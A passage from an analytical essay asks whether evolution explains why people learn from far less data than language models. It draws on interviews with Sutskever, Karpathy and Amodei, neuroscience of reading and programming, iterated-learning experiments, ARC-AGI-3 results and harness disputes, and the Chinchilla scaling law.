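Grimmer shows that selection under these conditions follows the gradient of a measure that meta-learning researchers already use, the sum of a network's performance over its whole training. He concludes that meta-learning can simulate evolution efficiently and faithfully. "Efficiently" is plausible, but "faithfully" is too strong, because the derivation assumes asexual reproduction, a genome made of continuous numbers, and mutations that are equally likely in every direction. Grimmer's result, like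 that of Whitelam and colleagues, describes the direction in which selection moves, not how much information it gets on the way.

This matters for his estimate that evolution had access to about 730 billion words in shaping the human capacity for language. He multiplies 20,000 words a day by 100,000 years, following a single line of parents and children. He calls it a remarkable coincidence that language models succeeded at about the same scale, since OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. But selection could not have stored nearly that much information. Hledík and colleagues calculated a limit of 600 bits per generation for a human-like population, so over the roughly 4,000 generations in 100,000 years, selection could have stored at most 2.4 million bits, the information in about 600,000 tokens of text. His word total also depends on following only one line of descent, and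 counting 10,000 people in each generation would make it 10,000 times larger.

Grimmer's proposal for the BabyLM Challenge doesn't depend on this estimate. He would let an outer loop use as much data as it needs, then test the resulting network on languages it hasn't seen, giving it only a child's amount of text in each.

A success would show that some starting state lets a network learn language about as efficiently as a child, which the argument from evolution requires, but not that natural selection found such a state. An outer loop that trains on billions of sentences gets far more detailed information about language than selection did. To show that selection could have found it, researchers would also have to limit how much the network inherits, as in the experiments with compressed genomes, and how much feedback the outer loop receives.

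### How the savings compare with the human difference

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation is the only one in which evolution reduces the amount of learning by a factor as large as the gap in word counts. An animal that had to learn all 20 connections would need about a million guesses on average, while an animal with only two left to learn needs four, about 260,000 times fewer. The reduction is this large only because the genes store nearly the whole answer, which a genome can't do for English or driving.

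When the network had to learn something new, the largest reduction in the data it needed was about tenfold, for formal languages from the same family as those used in meta-learning. On English, with roughly as many words as a young child might hear in a few years, the same meta-learned starting weights helped about as much as adding 2 per cent more text.

Even after a generous allowance for language models' extra knowledge, the gap in text was about 2,000-fold. Reducing the data needed by a factor of 10 would leave a 200-fold gap to explain, and reducing it by a factor of 1.6 would leave a 1,250-fold gap.

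Evolution may have supplied more than these experiments show, because the networks were small and their outer loops ran for at most a few thousand generations or tens of thousands of artificial languages. Natural selection had hundreds of millions of years and could change the structure of the brain, its learning rules and its rewards together. But if evolution accounts for most of the human advantage, it gave people an inheritance far more effective than any that researchers have yet given a network for learning natural language.

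## Can evolution explain fast learning of recent skills?

Computer programming is less than a century old, so natural selection cannot have prepared people specifically for it. If people still learn it from far less data than networks need, inherited knowledge of programming can't be the reason. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, used this point against the argument from evolution in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

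### The argument from recent skills

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain a good deal. He thinks it gave people "a small amount of the most useful information possible", and he finds the case strong for vision, hearing and movement, which human ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. His argument then goes as follows:

1. If a skill was useful to human ancestors for millions of years, an inherited prior could explain why people learn it so well.
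2. Mathematics and programming are too recent for selection to have supplied such a prior.
3. People still learn them quickly and reliably.
4. Therefore people probably learn well because of "better machine learning, period", and not so much because of a complicated prior.

He puts language in the same group as mathematics and programming, but with less confidence.

One of Sutskever's own examples casts doubt on the inference that if a skill is recent, people have no inherited prior that helps them learn it. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although a five-year-old is mostly at home and sees little variety. He allows that evolution might explain this, but cars are only a few decades older than computer programs. If an inherited visual system helps a child recognise cars, then an old prior can help people learn something new faster.

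### How quickly people learn mathematics and programming

To illustrate how quickly people can learn, Sutskever imagines two students of competitive programming, in which contestants solve algorithmic puzzles within a time limit. One practises for 10,000 hours and the other for 100. Both do very well, but the second will probably have the better career. He compares current models to the first student and says he knew someone like the second at university.

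Such students exist, but most people are not like them. *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses to violations* cites an estimate that as many as half of students who enrol in introductory programming courses drop them. Some surely leave for reasons other than difficulty, but the estimate doesn't suggest that programming comes easily to people in general.

Most beginners have also had more than ten years of school. Hauptman, Liu and Bedny (2024) point out in *Built to Adapt*, a review of how the brain acquires cultural skills, that children start learning letters and written numbers before school and continue into young adulthood. Just learning what exact number words mean takes them years. Learning to read is slow too. In *The emergence of the visual word form*, Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018) followed ten French children who could read almost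 nothing when they started school. The children read an average of 33 words a minute after one year and 59 after two, while most adults read more than 200.

Counting the years of school reduces the human advantage but doesn't remove it. Suppose a pupil has an hour of mathematics on 180 days a year for 12 years. At 9,000 words an hour, about the rate of continuous speech, the pupil takes in 19 million words. DeepSeekMath, a language model from 2024, trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, about 6,000 times as much, after already training on code and other text. It eventually solved about half of a set of problems from school competitions. A doctoral student in computer science who didn't much like mathematics solved about 40 per cent of them.

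The comparison is rough, since the student had studied for more than 12 years and nobody knows whether the model needed all of its data. But it supports a weaker version of Sutskever's premise, that people take years to learn mathematics but learn it from far less material than a model does.

Sutskever's evidence about reliability is less useful here. He describes a model that, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one and then brings back the first. Models have since become much better at programming, but they also had more training, so their progress doesn't show that they need less data.

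### Is language recent?

Hauptman and colleagues date the earliest writing to about 3200 BCE, roughly 200 generations ago. At Hledík and colleagues' limit of 600 bits per generation, selection could have stored at most 15 kilobytes since then, across all traits. Hardly any of that can concern reading, which most people could not do until the last two centuries, or programming, which has existed for about three generations.

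Spoken language is much older. In 100,000 years, selection could have stored up to 300 kilobytes, which is room for a good many learning biases. Hauptman and colleagues also give reasons to think that selection did prepare people for language:

- Deaf infants who have no access to a sign language begin to create one.
- Children who grow up with a sign language go through much the same stages as hearing children. They babble with their hands in the second half of the first year and produce two-word phrases at around two.
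- People who first gain access to a language in adolescence or later have difficulties with grammar.

Nothing similar happens with algebra or programming, which nearly everyone has to be taught.

These observations don't show how detailed the preparation is. In 2008, the cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued that genes could not have adapted to the arbitrary rules of particular grammars, because languages change much faster than genes. People could still inherit abilities that help with every language, such as a good memory for sequences.

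So language doesn't belong with mathematics and programming in this argument. This weakens the argument considerably, because the largest and best-studied differences in data concern language. Even if people learn programming with an excellent general method, they might learn their first language quickly for other reasons.

### Old abilities in new uses

A recent skill can draw on much older abilities. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Cohen (2007) call this neuronal recycling in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps*. They propose that a cultural invention such as reading takes over brain circuits that evolved for another purpose, if the old purpose is similar enough and the circuits can still change. In *Dehaene's First Law* (Edge), Dehaene also predicts that a skill is harder to learn the further it is from the older function.

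The best evidence comes from reading. In people who can read, a small region of the left visual cortex responds to written words, and it is in the same place whichever writing system they use. To see how this region develops, Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues scanned ten children six times between the end of kindergarten and the end of the first school year, and eight of them again a year later. The children looked at words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies, and had to press a button whenever the cartoon character Waldo appeared. This kept their attention on the screen without requiring them to read.

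Before the children started school, the researchers found no brain region that responded most to words. Within two to four months of starting, eight of the ten children had one, in the same place as in adults. Earlier scans showed that this patch of cortex had responded weakly to pictures, most of all to pictures of tools. It kept this response and developed a stronger one to words.

A child who starts to read can therefore use a visual system that already recognises small shapes. But recycling explains how earlier abilities help with later ones whether the earlier ones come from genes or from experience, and a six-year-old has had six years of practice at seeing.

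In mathematics, the older ability is probably inherited, at least in part, because newborns have a rough sense of number. Hauptman and colleagues doubt that this sense is enough to explain exact arithmetic. Brain scans show rough and exact numbers in neighbouring areas, but a program trained to read the number of dots from a person's brain activity fails when the person looks at digits instead. "Exactly seven" is very different from "about seven", so the long time children take to learn exact number words fits Dehaene's prediction.

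Liu and Bedny scanned 22 people before and after their first programming course (*Computer Programming Instruction Rapidly “Recycles” Logical Algorithm Representations in Fronto-Parietal Reasoning Systems*, 2025). Before the course, they read algorithms in plain English that used "if" conditions, which carry out a step only in certain cases, and "for" loops, which repeat a step for each item in a list. A network in the frontal and parietal parts of the brain that people also use for logical reasoning already represented these algorithms. After a semester of Python, the same groups of neurons represented the code. Bedny concludes in OneNeuro Initiative's *Researchers watched students’ brains as they learned to program* (2025) that a student's brain "already has the neural foundations for programming" by the time they reach college.

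A first-year student has also had about 18 years to build those foundations. Recipes and board games, for example, are full of conditions and repeated steps. Hauptman and colleagues leave open how much of this reasoning ability is intrinsic and how much children learn. The scans also don't show how many fewer lessons the students needed because of it.

People recycle a fairly specialised ability to recognise shapes when they learn to read, but when they learn to program they recycle an ability to reason about rules of almost any kind. If this reasoning ability is inherited, it looks more like the general advantage that Sutskever has in mind than like a complicated prior.

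### Skills that have adapted to their learners

A skill can also be easy to learn because earlier learners have changed it. Words and rules that people find hard to remember tend to disappear, so a language that has passed through many generations should suit human learners better than an arbitrary one. Christiansen and Chater argued that this explains the fit between languages and brains better than the evolution of special genes for grammar. In Scientific American's *The Brain and the Written Word*, Dehaene similarly suggests that people formed letters from shapes the visual system already handled well, such as the Y where a branch divides.

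*The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World* describes how Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith tested the idea in the laboratory in 2008. They made up random words for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The first participant learned the words for about half of the pictures and then had to name all 27. These answers became the language for the next participant, and so on through a chain of ten people. The participants believed they were just repeating what they had learned.

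The languages became easier to learn as they passed down the chains. In the first chains, this happened because words disappeared, until one word might stand for everything that moved sideways. The researchers then ran new chains in which they removed duplicate words before teaching each language to the next person, and regular patterns appeared. In one language, the beginning of a word came to indicate the colour and the end the movement, so people could often name pictures they had never seen.

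Regularity of this kind can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Learning 27 unrelated words takes 27 examples. If every word instead combines one of three parts for colour, one of three for shape and one of three for movement, three well-chosen examples contain all nine parts. A learner who expects this structure and can tell where each part ends can work out the other 24 words.

Some structure emerges even when people memorise meaningless strings. In *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017) asked people to memorise 15 strings of consonants that had little pattern and then recall them all. The next person memorised the recalled strings, again in chains of ten. Between participants, the researchers consistently swapped each letter for another, so that familiar acronyms or neighbouring keys on the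 keyboard could not give lasting help. The strings still became increasingly structured, with reusable chunks like those in natural language. So quite general limits on memory can shape a language, without any inborn knowledge of grammar.

Culture can therefore make a weak inherited bias much more useful, because the material people learn from comes to fit learners who have that bias. A network with different biases lacks this advantage when it learns from the same material. Culture could also help people learn recent skills in this way, since people choose notation they find convenient. Python, for example, borrows "if", "for" and "return" from English.

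But a regular language is easier to learn for any learner that prefers simple patterns, including many networks. People would have an advantage only with features that suit biases specific to humans. Pressures other than learning also shape a language. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations* concludes that how easy a system is to use can matter more than how easy it is to learn.

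The explanation works less well for mathematics and programming than for language. People can improve the notation for prime numbers, but they can't change which numbers are prime. Programming has had only a few decades to adapt, and researchers who study how people learn it report that the usual teaching methods don't match how people learn best.

### Where a better learning method would come from

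A better learning method would itself be inherited. Selection could have favoured it before mathematics or programming existed, because ancestors who coped better with unfamiliar food, tools or rivals would have left more offspring. Sutskever's argument therefore counts against inherited knowledge of these subjects, but not against evolution as an explanation for learning them quickly.

Sutskever himself gives emotions as an example of something general that evolution may have supplied. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that emotions are part of the brain's value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something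 went wrong, and can learn from it before the game ends. Learner drivers likewise feel when they are driving badly, even if no instructor is there to score them.

Sutskever thinks these emotions are fairly simple, and that their simplicity is why they are still useful in a world so different from the one in which they evolved. But a single case recalled from memory is weak evidence for this.

Besides a complicated prior and a better method, there is a third possibility, which is a simple prior. A learner might expect short rules to be more likely than long ones, or expect complicated things to consist of parts that recur elsewhere. These general expectations would help with mathematics, and they would also have helped a hunter interpret tracks. We can't tell from how fast people learn algebra whether they benefit from expectations like these or from a more effective rule for changing synapses.

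Brain scans of people born blind suggest that at least some of the brain's machinery is very general. Hauptman and colleagues report that parts of the visual cortex in these people take on language and mathematics. Selection shaped this tissue largely for sight, but it can learn to contribute to very different tasks. The scans don't show how much data this learning requires.

### Telling the explanations apart

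Researchers could test how well people learn in domains designed to make their usual expectations useless. People's lead over networks should shrink there if it comes from general priors, but mostly remain if it comes from a better learning rule. The video game with disguised objects was only a partial test, because the players kept many of their priors.

A 1961 experiment by Roger Shepard and colleagues removes more of them. They asked people to sort eight figures, which differed in shape, colour and size, into two groups of four. People learned quickly when one feature decided the group. They were slowest when the group depended on whether a figure had an odd number of certain features, as in the parities that Valiant proved selection cannot learn. But a learner can memorise the answers for eight figures, so a useful comparison with networks would need many more.

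To measure how much culture contributes, researchers could run Kirby's chains with networks in place of people, then teach the languages from both the human and network chains to people and networks. If each group needed fewer examples to learn the languages its own kind had shaped, some of the human advantage would come from how well the material fits the learner.

Researchers could further test Dehaene's prediction by teaching people two new skills that are equally complicated but differ in how closely they resemble an older skill. A large difference in learning time would be evidence for recycling over a learning method that works equally well for everything.

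Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues also mention one adult who learned to read over two years. The brain region for words emerged slowly in this adult, over many months, but appeared in the children soon after they started school. The adult had inherited a human visual system too, and had used it for decades longer. This single case suggests that learning to read quickly may also depend on how readily the brain changes at a given age, which is a feature of the learning process rather than knowledge about letters.

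## Which part of machine training corresponds to evolution?

Pretraining could correspond to evolution or to childhood, and which one it is determines whether it is fair to compare a model's trillions of tokens with the words one person hears and reads. Researchers have given four different answers.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still a decade away*. His example is a newborn zebra that runs after its mother within minutes, much like Zador's colt. He says AI developers also need a good starting point for later training. They don't know how to rerun the evolution that produced the zebra's abilities, so the practical way to get that starting point is to imitate internet documents.

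Karpathy's reasons come partly from an early failure at OpenAI, where he worked on programs meant to learn to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, guided only by rewards. A network with random parameters presses keys at random, so it rarely completes a task and gets a reward to learn from. Developers now train such programs successfully, but they start from a language model. Pretraining thus makes learning from rewards possible, as inherited abilities do for an animal.

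Patel objected that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy mostly agreed, since the genome can't store a brain's connections. But he thinks that during pretraining a model picks up facts and, separately, develops internal procedures, including the ones it uses for in-context learning. Only the procedures resemble what evolution supplies, and Karpathy suspects that the facts interfere with them. In an example quoted by Willison (2025), AI models kept misunderstanding nanochat, a program Karpathy had written in an unusual style, because they remembered the typical ways of doing things too well. Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can still solve problems.

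His claim is therefore about what pretraining achieves, and he doesn't say that it works like natural selection. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) go further and argue that training a language model is a form of evolution. They borrow a classification from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which natural selection alone shapes the behaviour of "Darwinian creatures", while "Skinnerian creatures" also learn from rewards during their lives. They class language models as Darwinian creatures because the random starting parameters and each small step of training provide the variation, human text is the environment, and prediction error determines which settings survive.

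Some researchers say that language models refute the theory that children are born with a universal grammar, because the models learn grammar without one. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro reply that training corresponds to the evolution that gave children their grammar, so it is not evidence about how children learn.

The argument treats each step of gradient descent as a small mutation, although mutations are blind and gradient steps are not. The timescales don't match well either. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro say, using a figure from ChatGPT, that one person would need 2,855 years to read GPT-3's training text without a break, which they consider close to an evolutionary scale. But that is only about 115 generations, and they date the evolution of language to tens or hundreds of thousands of years. They also describe a network's design as a "digital genome" because it limits what training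 can find. But if the design is the genome, training should correspond to what happens to a creature after conception.

### Pretraining as a lifetime of learning

Turing and Byrnes draw that conclusion, and give the part of evolution to the engineers who try out designs and training methods.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope supports a similar reading by counting updates. If a brain changes its connections twice a second, it makes more than 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years. In the same time, evolution updates the genome once, and death then erases everything the brain has learned. No AI company trains a network for a billion steps, deletes it, changes the design slightly and starts again. Companies do try out different designs, but Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final training run.

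Pope set out to show that human evolution is a poor guide to whether AI abilities will suddenly jump. His argument also bears on learning from data, but the number of updates matters less than whether their results are kept. Each update in pretraining averages over millions of tokens, so a large run makes perhaps a few hundred thousand updates. Human ancestors have gone through roughly that many generations since they separated from the ancestors of chimpanzees, so the number alone would make pretraining look more like evolution than like a lifetime. The better reason to compare pretraining with a lifetime is that, like a brain and unlike a line of descent, it keeps what it has learned from one step to the next.

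This answer also has a weakness, because engineers have been searching for good designs for only a few decades, and an untrained network has far less useful structure than a newborn's brain. Pretraining may therefore have to supply some of the structure a newborn inherits, as well as what it would learn after birth.

### Something in between, or no counterpart

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei acknowledged that models and humans really do differ in sample efficiency. He suggested that the difference comes from the starting point, since a human brain begins with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He therefore places pretraining and training by reward somewhere between evolution and human learning. He places in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. A model can adapt to a million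 tokens of documents, far more than a person can hold in mind at once, but its parameters stay the same.

Figures from Patel's interview with Karpathy illustrate how different learning in training is from learning from the input. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, so the parameters can hold only about 0.07 bits per token. When the model processes its input, it stores about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results for each token, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares what the parameters hold to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the intermediate results to working memory. Most of those 320 kilobytes must be redundant, since a token of text carries only a few bits of information. But the figures suggest why a model can answer detailed questions about a chapter in its input and only rough ones about a book in its training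 data.

Amodei's answer is hard to prove wrong because "between" covers a wide range. He offers it tentatively and guesses that the puzzle probably doesn't matter in practice.

Sutskever told Patel that he didn't think pretraining had any human counterpart. When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, he agreed that pretraining resembles both and "tries to play the role of both", but he also saw big differences. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. Both comparisons have trouble explaining why models combine wide knowledge with shallow understanding. A very long childhood should deepen understanding as well as add facts, and evolution produces newborns that know few facts and learn quickly.

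### A prediction that separates the answers

An accountant who changes jobs may need a few days and some help from a colleague to learn an unfamiliar program. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, a pretrained model should also learn such a skill from little data, since it already has its equivalent of what humans inherit and has read more than any accountant. But if pretraining is a lifetime of learning by an inefficient method, the model should need a lot of data for the next skill too, because it has to learn it by the same method.

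| Pretraining corresponds to | Held by | What a new skill should cost a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Karpathy, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro | About as much data as an adult needs |
| Something between evolution and learning | Amodei | More than an adult needs, but less as training becomes broader |
| Learning within a lifetime | Turing, Byrnes, Pope | Still a lot, if the method of learning is the problem |
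| Nothing | Sutskever | No definite amount, but the skill should stay shallow |

These predictions follow from the comparisons, but not everyone in the table has stated them. Karpathy could say that a crude substitute for evolution produces a crude learner. His comparison would then still hold, but it would no longer justify the model's need for data.

If a model still needs enormous amounts of data to learn something new after pretraining, that is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining corresponds to evolution. Learning from little data would be weaker evidence for that idea, because it could come from either a good substitute for evolution or the equivalent of a good education. An adult, for example, learns a new program easily partly because she has used other programs.

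### What a new skill costs

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that teaching a model a new skill still takes a great deal of expert work. He cites job advertisements from companies that sell training data, which seek people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to write market research. He says that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and scoring rules and explain their reasoning. A person who learned this way would need decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of exercises to master formatting a Word file.

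The way developers train models by reward helps explain the expense. In the simplest version, Sutskever says, a model may take thousands of steps to produce a solution, and the score for that solution becomes the training signal for every step. If the model makes 999 good moves and one fatal mistake, all 1,000 get the same bad score, and only many more attempts can show which one was at fault. The model also learns nothing from a task it never solves. Patel says this is why developers hire so many experts, whose examples make correct solutions likely enough for the model to find some by itself.

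Patel's evidence concerns what companies buy, which may be more than a model needs. He gives no measurements of how well a model performs after ten examples, a hundred or a thousand. As with driverless cars, companies also need more reliability than anyone expects of a beginner. Still, a trainee usually manages with one or two teachers, and the waste would have to be very large to explain why a model gets hundreds.

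His example from robotics doesn't depend on what companies choose to buy. He says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended tasks with robots. But few of those systems learned from text alone or had anything like a human sense of movement, so the example may show how much people inherit that helps them move.

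In the interview with Amodei, Patel asked why companies build special training tasks for programs such as Slack if models can already learn so well from their input. Amodei answered that Anthropic doesn't aim to teach every skill separately, just as pretraining doesn't aim to show a model every possible sentence. He recalled that GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text and didn't generalise well to other text. GPT-2 learned from a much wider selection of web pages and began to do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, such a model could continue the pattern, which is a rough form of statistical regression. Amodei thinks training by reward is broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to programming and then to many other tasks.

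If Amodei is right, most of the expert data is needed only once, just as the shared weights in Baxter's model are learned only once, and each further skill should need less of it. Patel reports that the companies supplying this data earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. Those figures don't refute Amodei, because total spending could rise while the cost per skill falls. To test his claim, somebody would have to publish how many examples successive models need to reach the same level in a skill that is new to all of them.

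Sutskever suspects that developers choose training tasks that resemble the public tests they want their models to pass, so the models' scores improve more than their general ability. A good test therefore needs tasks that nobody has prepared the model for.

### Unfamiliar languages and unfamiliar games

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose one such test, which is to teach a trained model a language that was missing from its data. If training is like the evolution of human language, they expect the model to learn a natural language from relatively little data and to struggle, as people do, with an invented one that breaks universal rules. They report no experiment of this kind. But in 2024, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Google reported that the model translated from English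 into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The model learned very quickly, but unlike a child, it had a grammar book and already knew many languages.

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a larger test, a collection of 135 short games that apply Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or even the goal. The designers rely only on basic ideas such as solid objects, simple physics and agents with goals, and avoid letters, numbers and recognisable pictures.

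Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them could finish. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, though most participants may have failed the harder ones.

The score depends on how many actions the AI needs to complete a level, compared with a person who is also seeing the game for the first time:

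level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure comes from the median player among those who completed the level. If that person took 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the AI gets 25 per cent for the level. If it takes 100, it gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more because the first is meant to be easy. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last five fifteenths. An AI that completes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, then gets stuck, scores 6/15 × 25 per cent, or 10 per cent.

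Only actions in the game count toward the score, and the AI can think for any length of time between them. Each action provides one new observation of how the game works, so the score directly measures sample efficiency.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. An AI that completed only the first level of each game, as efficiently as a person, would have scored nearly 7 per cent. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the same standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

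The models that failed in March had also been pretrained, so pretraining on an enormous amount of text isn't enough to make a model learn new games as efficiently as people do. This counts against simply equating pretraining with evolution. But Astra's result is evidence that a network trained by gradient descent doesn't have to remain a slow learner. Astra worked out unfamiliar rules from a few observations, without any change to its parameters. It kept short notes in a private notation on where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned.

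These notes were useful only within a game. A person who plays for a month remembers the games afterwards, but a model has to keep its notes or go through more training. The model learns quickly from its input, while changing its parameters takes a lot of computation. This combination fits Amodei's scheme better than the other three.

The source of Astra's ability is less clear. The foundation believes that developers, on purpose or not, trained earlier models on large numbers of puzzles like those in its previous tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the right colour for each number code in those puzzles although the prompt didn't mention the code. The foundation keeps 110 of the new games private and made them different from the public ones, so a model can't simply have memorised them. But training on thousands of similar games could have taught Astra what such games are usually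 like. Astra would then have something like an inherited prior for small puzzle games, and the result would be weak evidence of how fast it learns anything else. The human players had presumably also seen other video games, though not thousands of them.

### The dispute over harnesses

A model can play a game only through a harness, which is software that passes it the pictures, carries out its actions and controls how much it remembers between moves. Scores depend heavily on this software.

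OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was. According to The Decoder, that harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the record became too long. ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair.

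ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model kept only the notes it wrote, while the second harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning and summarised long games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

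With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the middle human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent.

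The second harness, which adds memory but no hints about the games, may allow a fairer comparison with people. Human players remember why they made their last move. A model that loses its reasoning after every action has to reconstruct it from notes, so a low score may reflect poor memory rather than slow learning.

When a harness contains strategies for these games, the score partly measures what the human designers worked out. Researchers hired by the foundation developed some of these harnesses using three of the public games and then tried them on others. With one of them, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and stayed at zero on another. The same caution applies to Tycho, a purpose-built system that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists at 100 per cent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

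The foundation took the 97.1 per cent as evidence that models can see the games well enough and that something else caused their earlier difficulty. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning in these games. If so, part of the rise since March may come from better reading of the grids rather than faster learning.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", meaning a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and people can finish most of them in a few minutes. Patel's examples are skills that people develop over months and then keep, such as drafting a securities filing that satisfies a demanding client. Astra's success at the games therefore doesn't contradict his claim that such skills remain expensive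 to teach.

### Text is a human product

All four answers compare how people and models learn, but people and models also differ in what they learn from. Natural selection produced eyes, memory and language from variants that happened to survive, with no existing examples to copy. A language model learns from text written by people who already had evolved brains and usually many years of education. Sutskever describes this text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". Karpathy draws a similar contrast when he says that developers are building ghosts rather than animals, because the models arise by imitating what people have written.

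A model can therefore acquire some products of evolution through its data. People divide the world into objects, places and other people with intentions, probably in part because of how their brains evolved, and nearly every page of text reflects those divisions. Text already has separate words for a cup and the table under it, while a network trained on raw video has to learn that they are two things.

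A model trained on text also receives what culture has accumulated. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned reached the next, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. This is a rough guess, because it assumes that one change in a brain is worth as much as one change in the genome. But a sentence such as "these mushrooms are poisonous" clearly lets a reader learn this without the danger of eating them. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued in 2025 that large models are best understood as a cultural and social technology, like writing or print, that gives people access to what others have worked out.

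Children benefit from culture too, through conversation and school, so culture doesn't give models an advantage that people lack. But a child inherits the results of evolution, while a model has to recover them from their traces in text. That may take a great deal of data, and the traces are uneven. Writers explain arguments in detail, but they rarely describe how to keep one's balance or how hard to grip an egg, because they do these things without knowing how. This could be one reason language models reason far better than robots handle objects.

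A comparison that counts evolution in favour of the child should therefore also count the evolution and education of the people who wrote the model's training text. Karpathy's early programs at OpenAI had no such text to learn from, and they barely learned to use a web page.

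## What else could explain the difference in data?

People differ from networks in more than what they know at birth. A brain has far more connections than a language model has parameters, it can replay an experience afterwards, and a person partly chooses what to experience next. If natural selection produced any of these advantages, evolution could still explain the difference in data, though not through inherited knowledge. The same is true of a better learning method. Developers with plenty of text also have little reason to get as much as possible out of each page, so networks use more data regardless of what evolution gave people.

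### A much larger network

According to the figures in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a brain has about 20 times as many synapses as a leading model has parameters. Larger networks generally need less text to reach a given level of performance, so size might explain some of the difference in data, though nobody knows whether one synapse does about as much as one parameter.

Patel replies with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, after training more than 400 language models. People call it the Chinchilla law, after one of those models:

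*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

- *L* is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.
- *N* is the number of parameters.
- *D* is the number of tokens in the training text.
- *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable.
- *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that make the formula fit the results.

*A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from having too little text. Unlimited parameters would remove the parameter term. A developer could then use less text, until the text term had grown by the same amount and the loss was back to its original level. The larger the parameter term was originally, the more text this would save.

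Suppose the developer had originally chosen *N* and *D* to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so 1 per cent more parameters means 1 per cent less text. At the best balance, a small exchange of this kind leaves the loss unchanged, which requires:

α × *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> = β × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

The parameter term is therefore β/α times the text term, and together they come to (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>. With unlimited parameters, a smaller amount of text *D*′ gives the same loss if:

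*B*/*D*′<sup>β</sup> = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

Solving for the saving gives:

*D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

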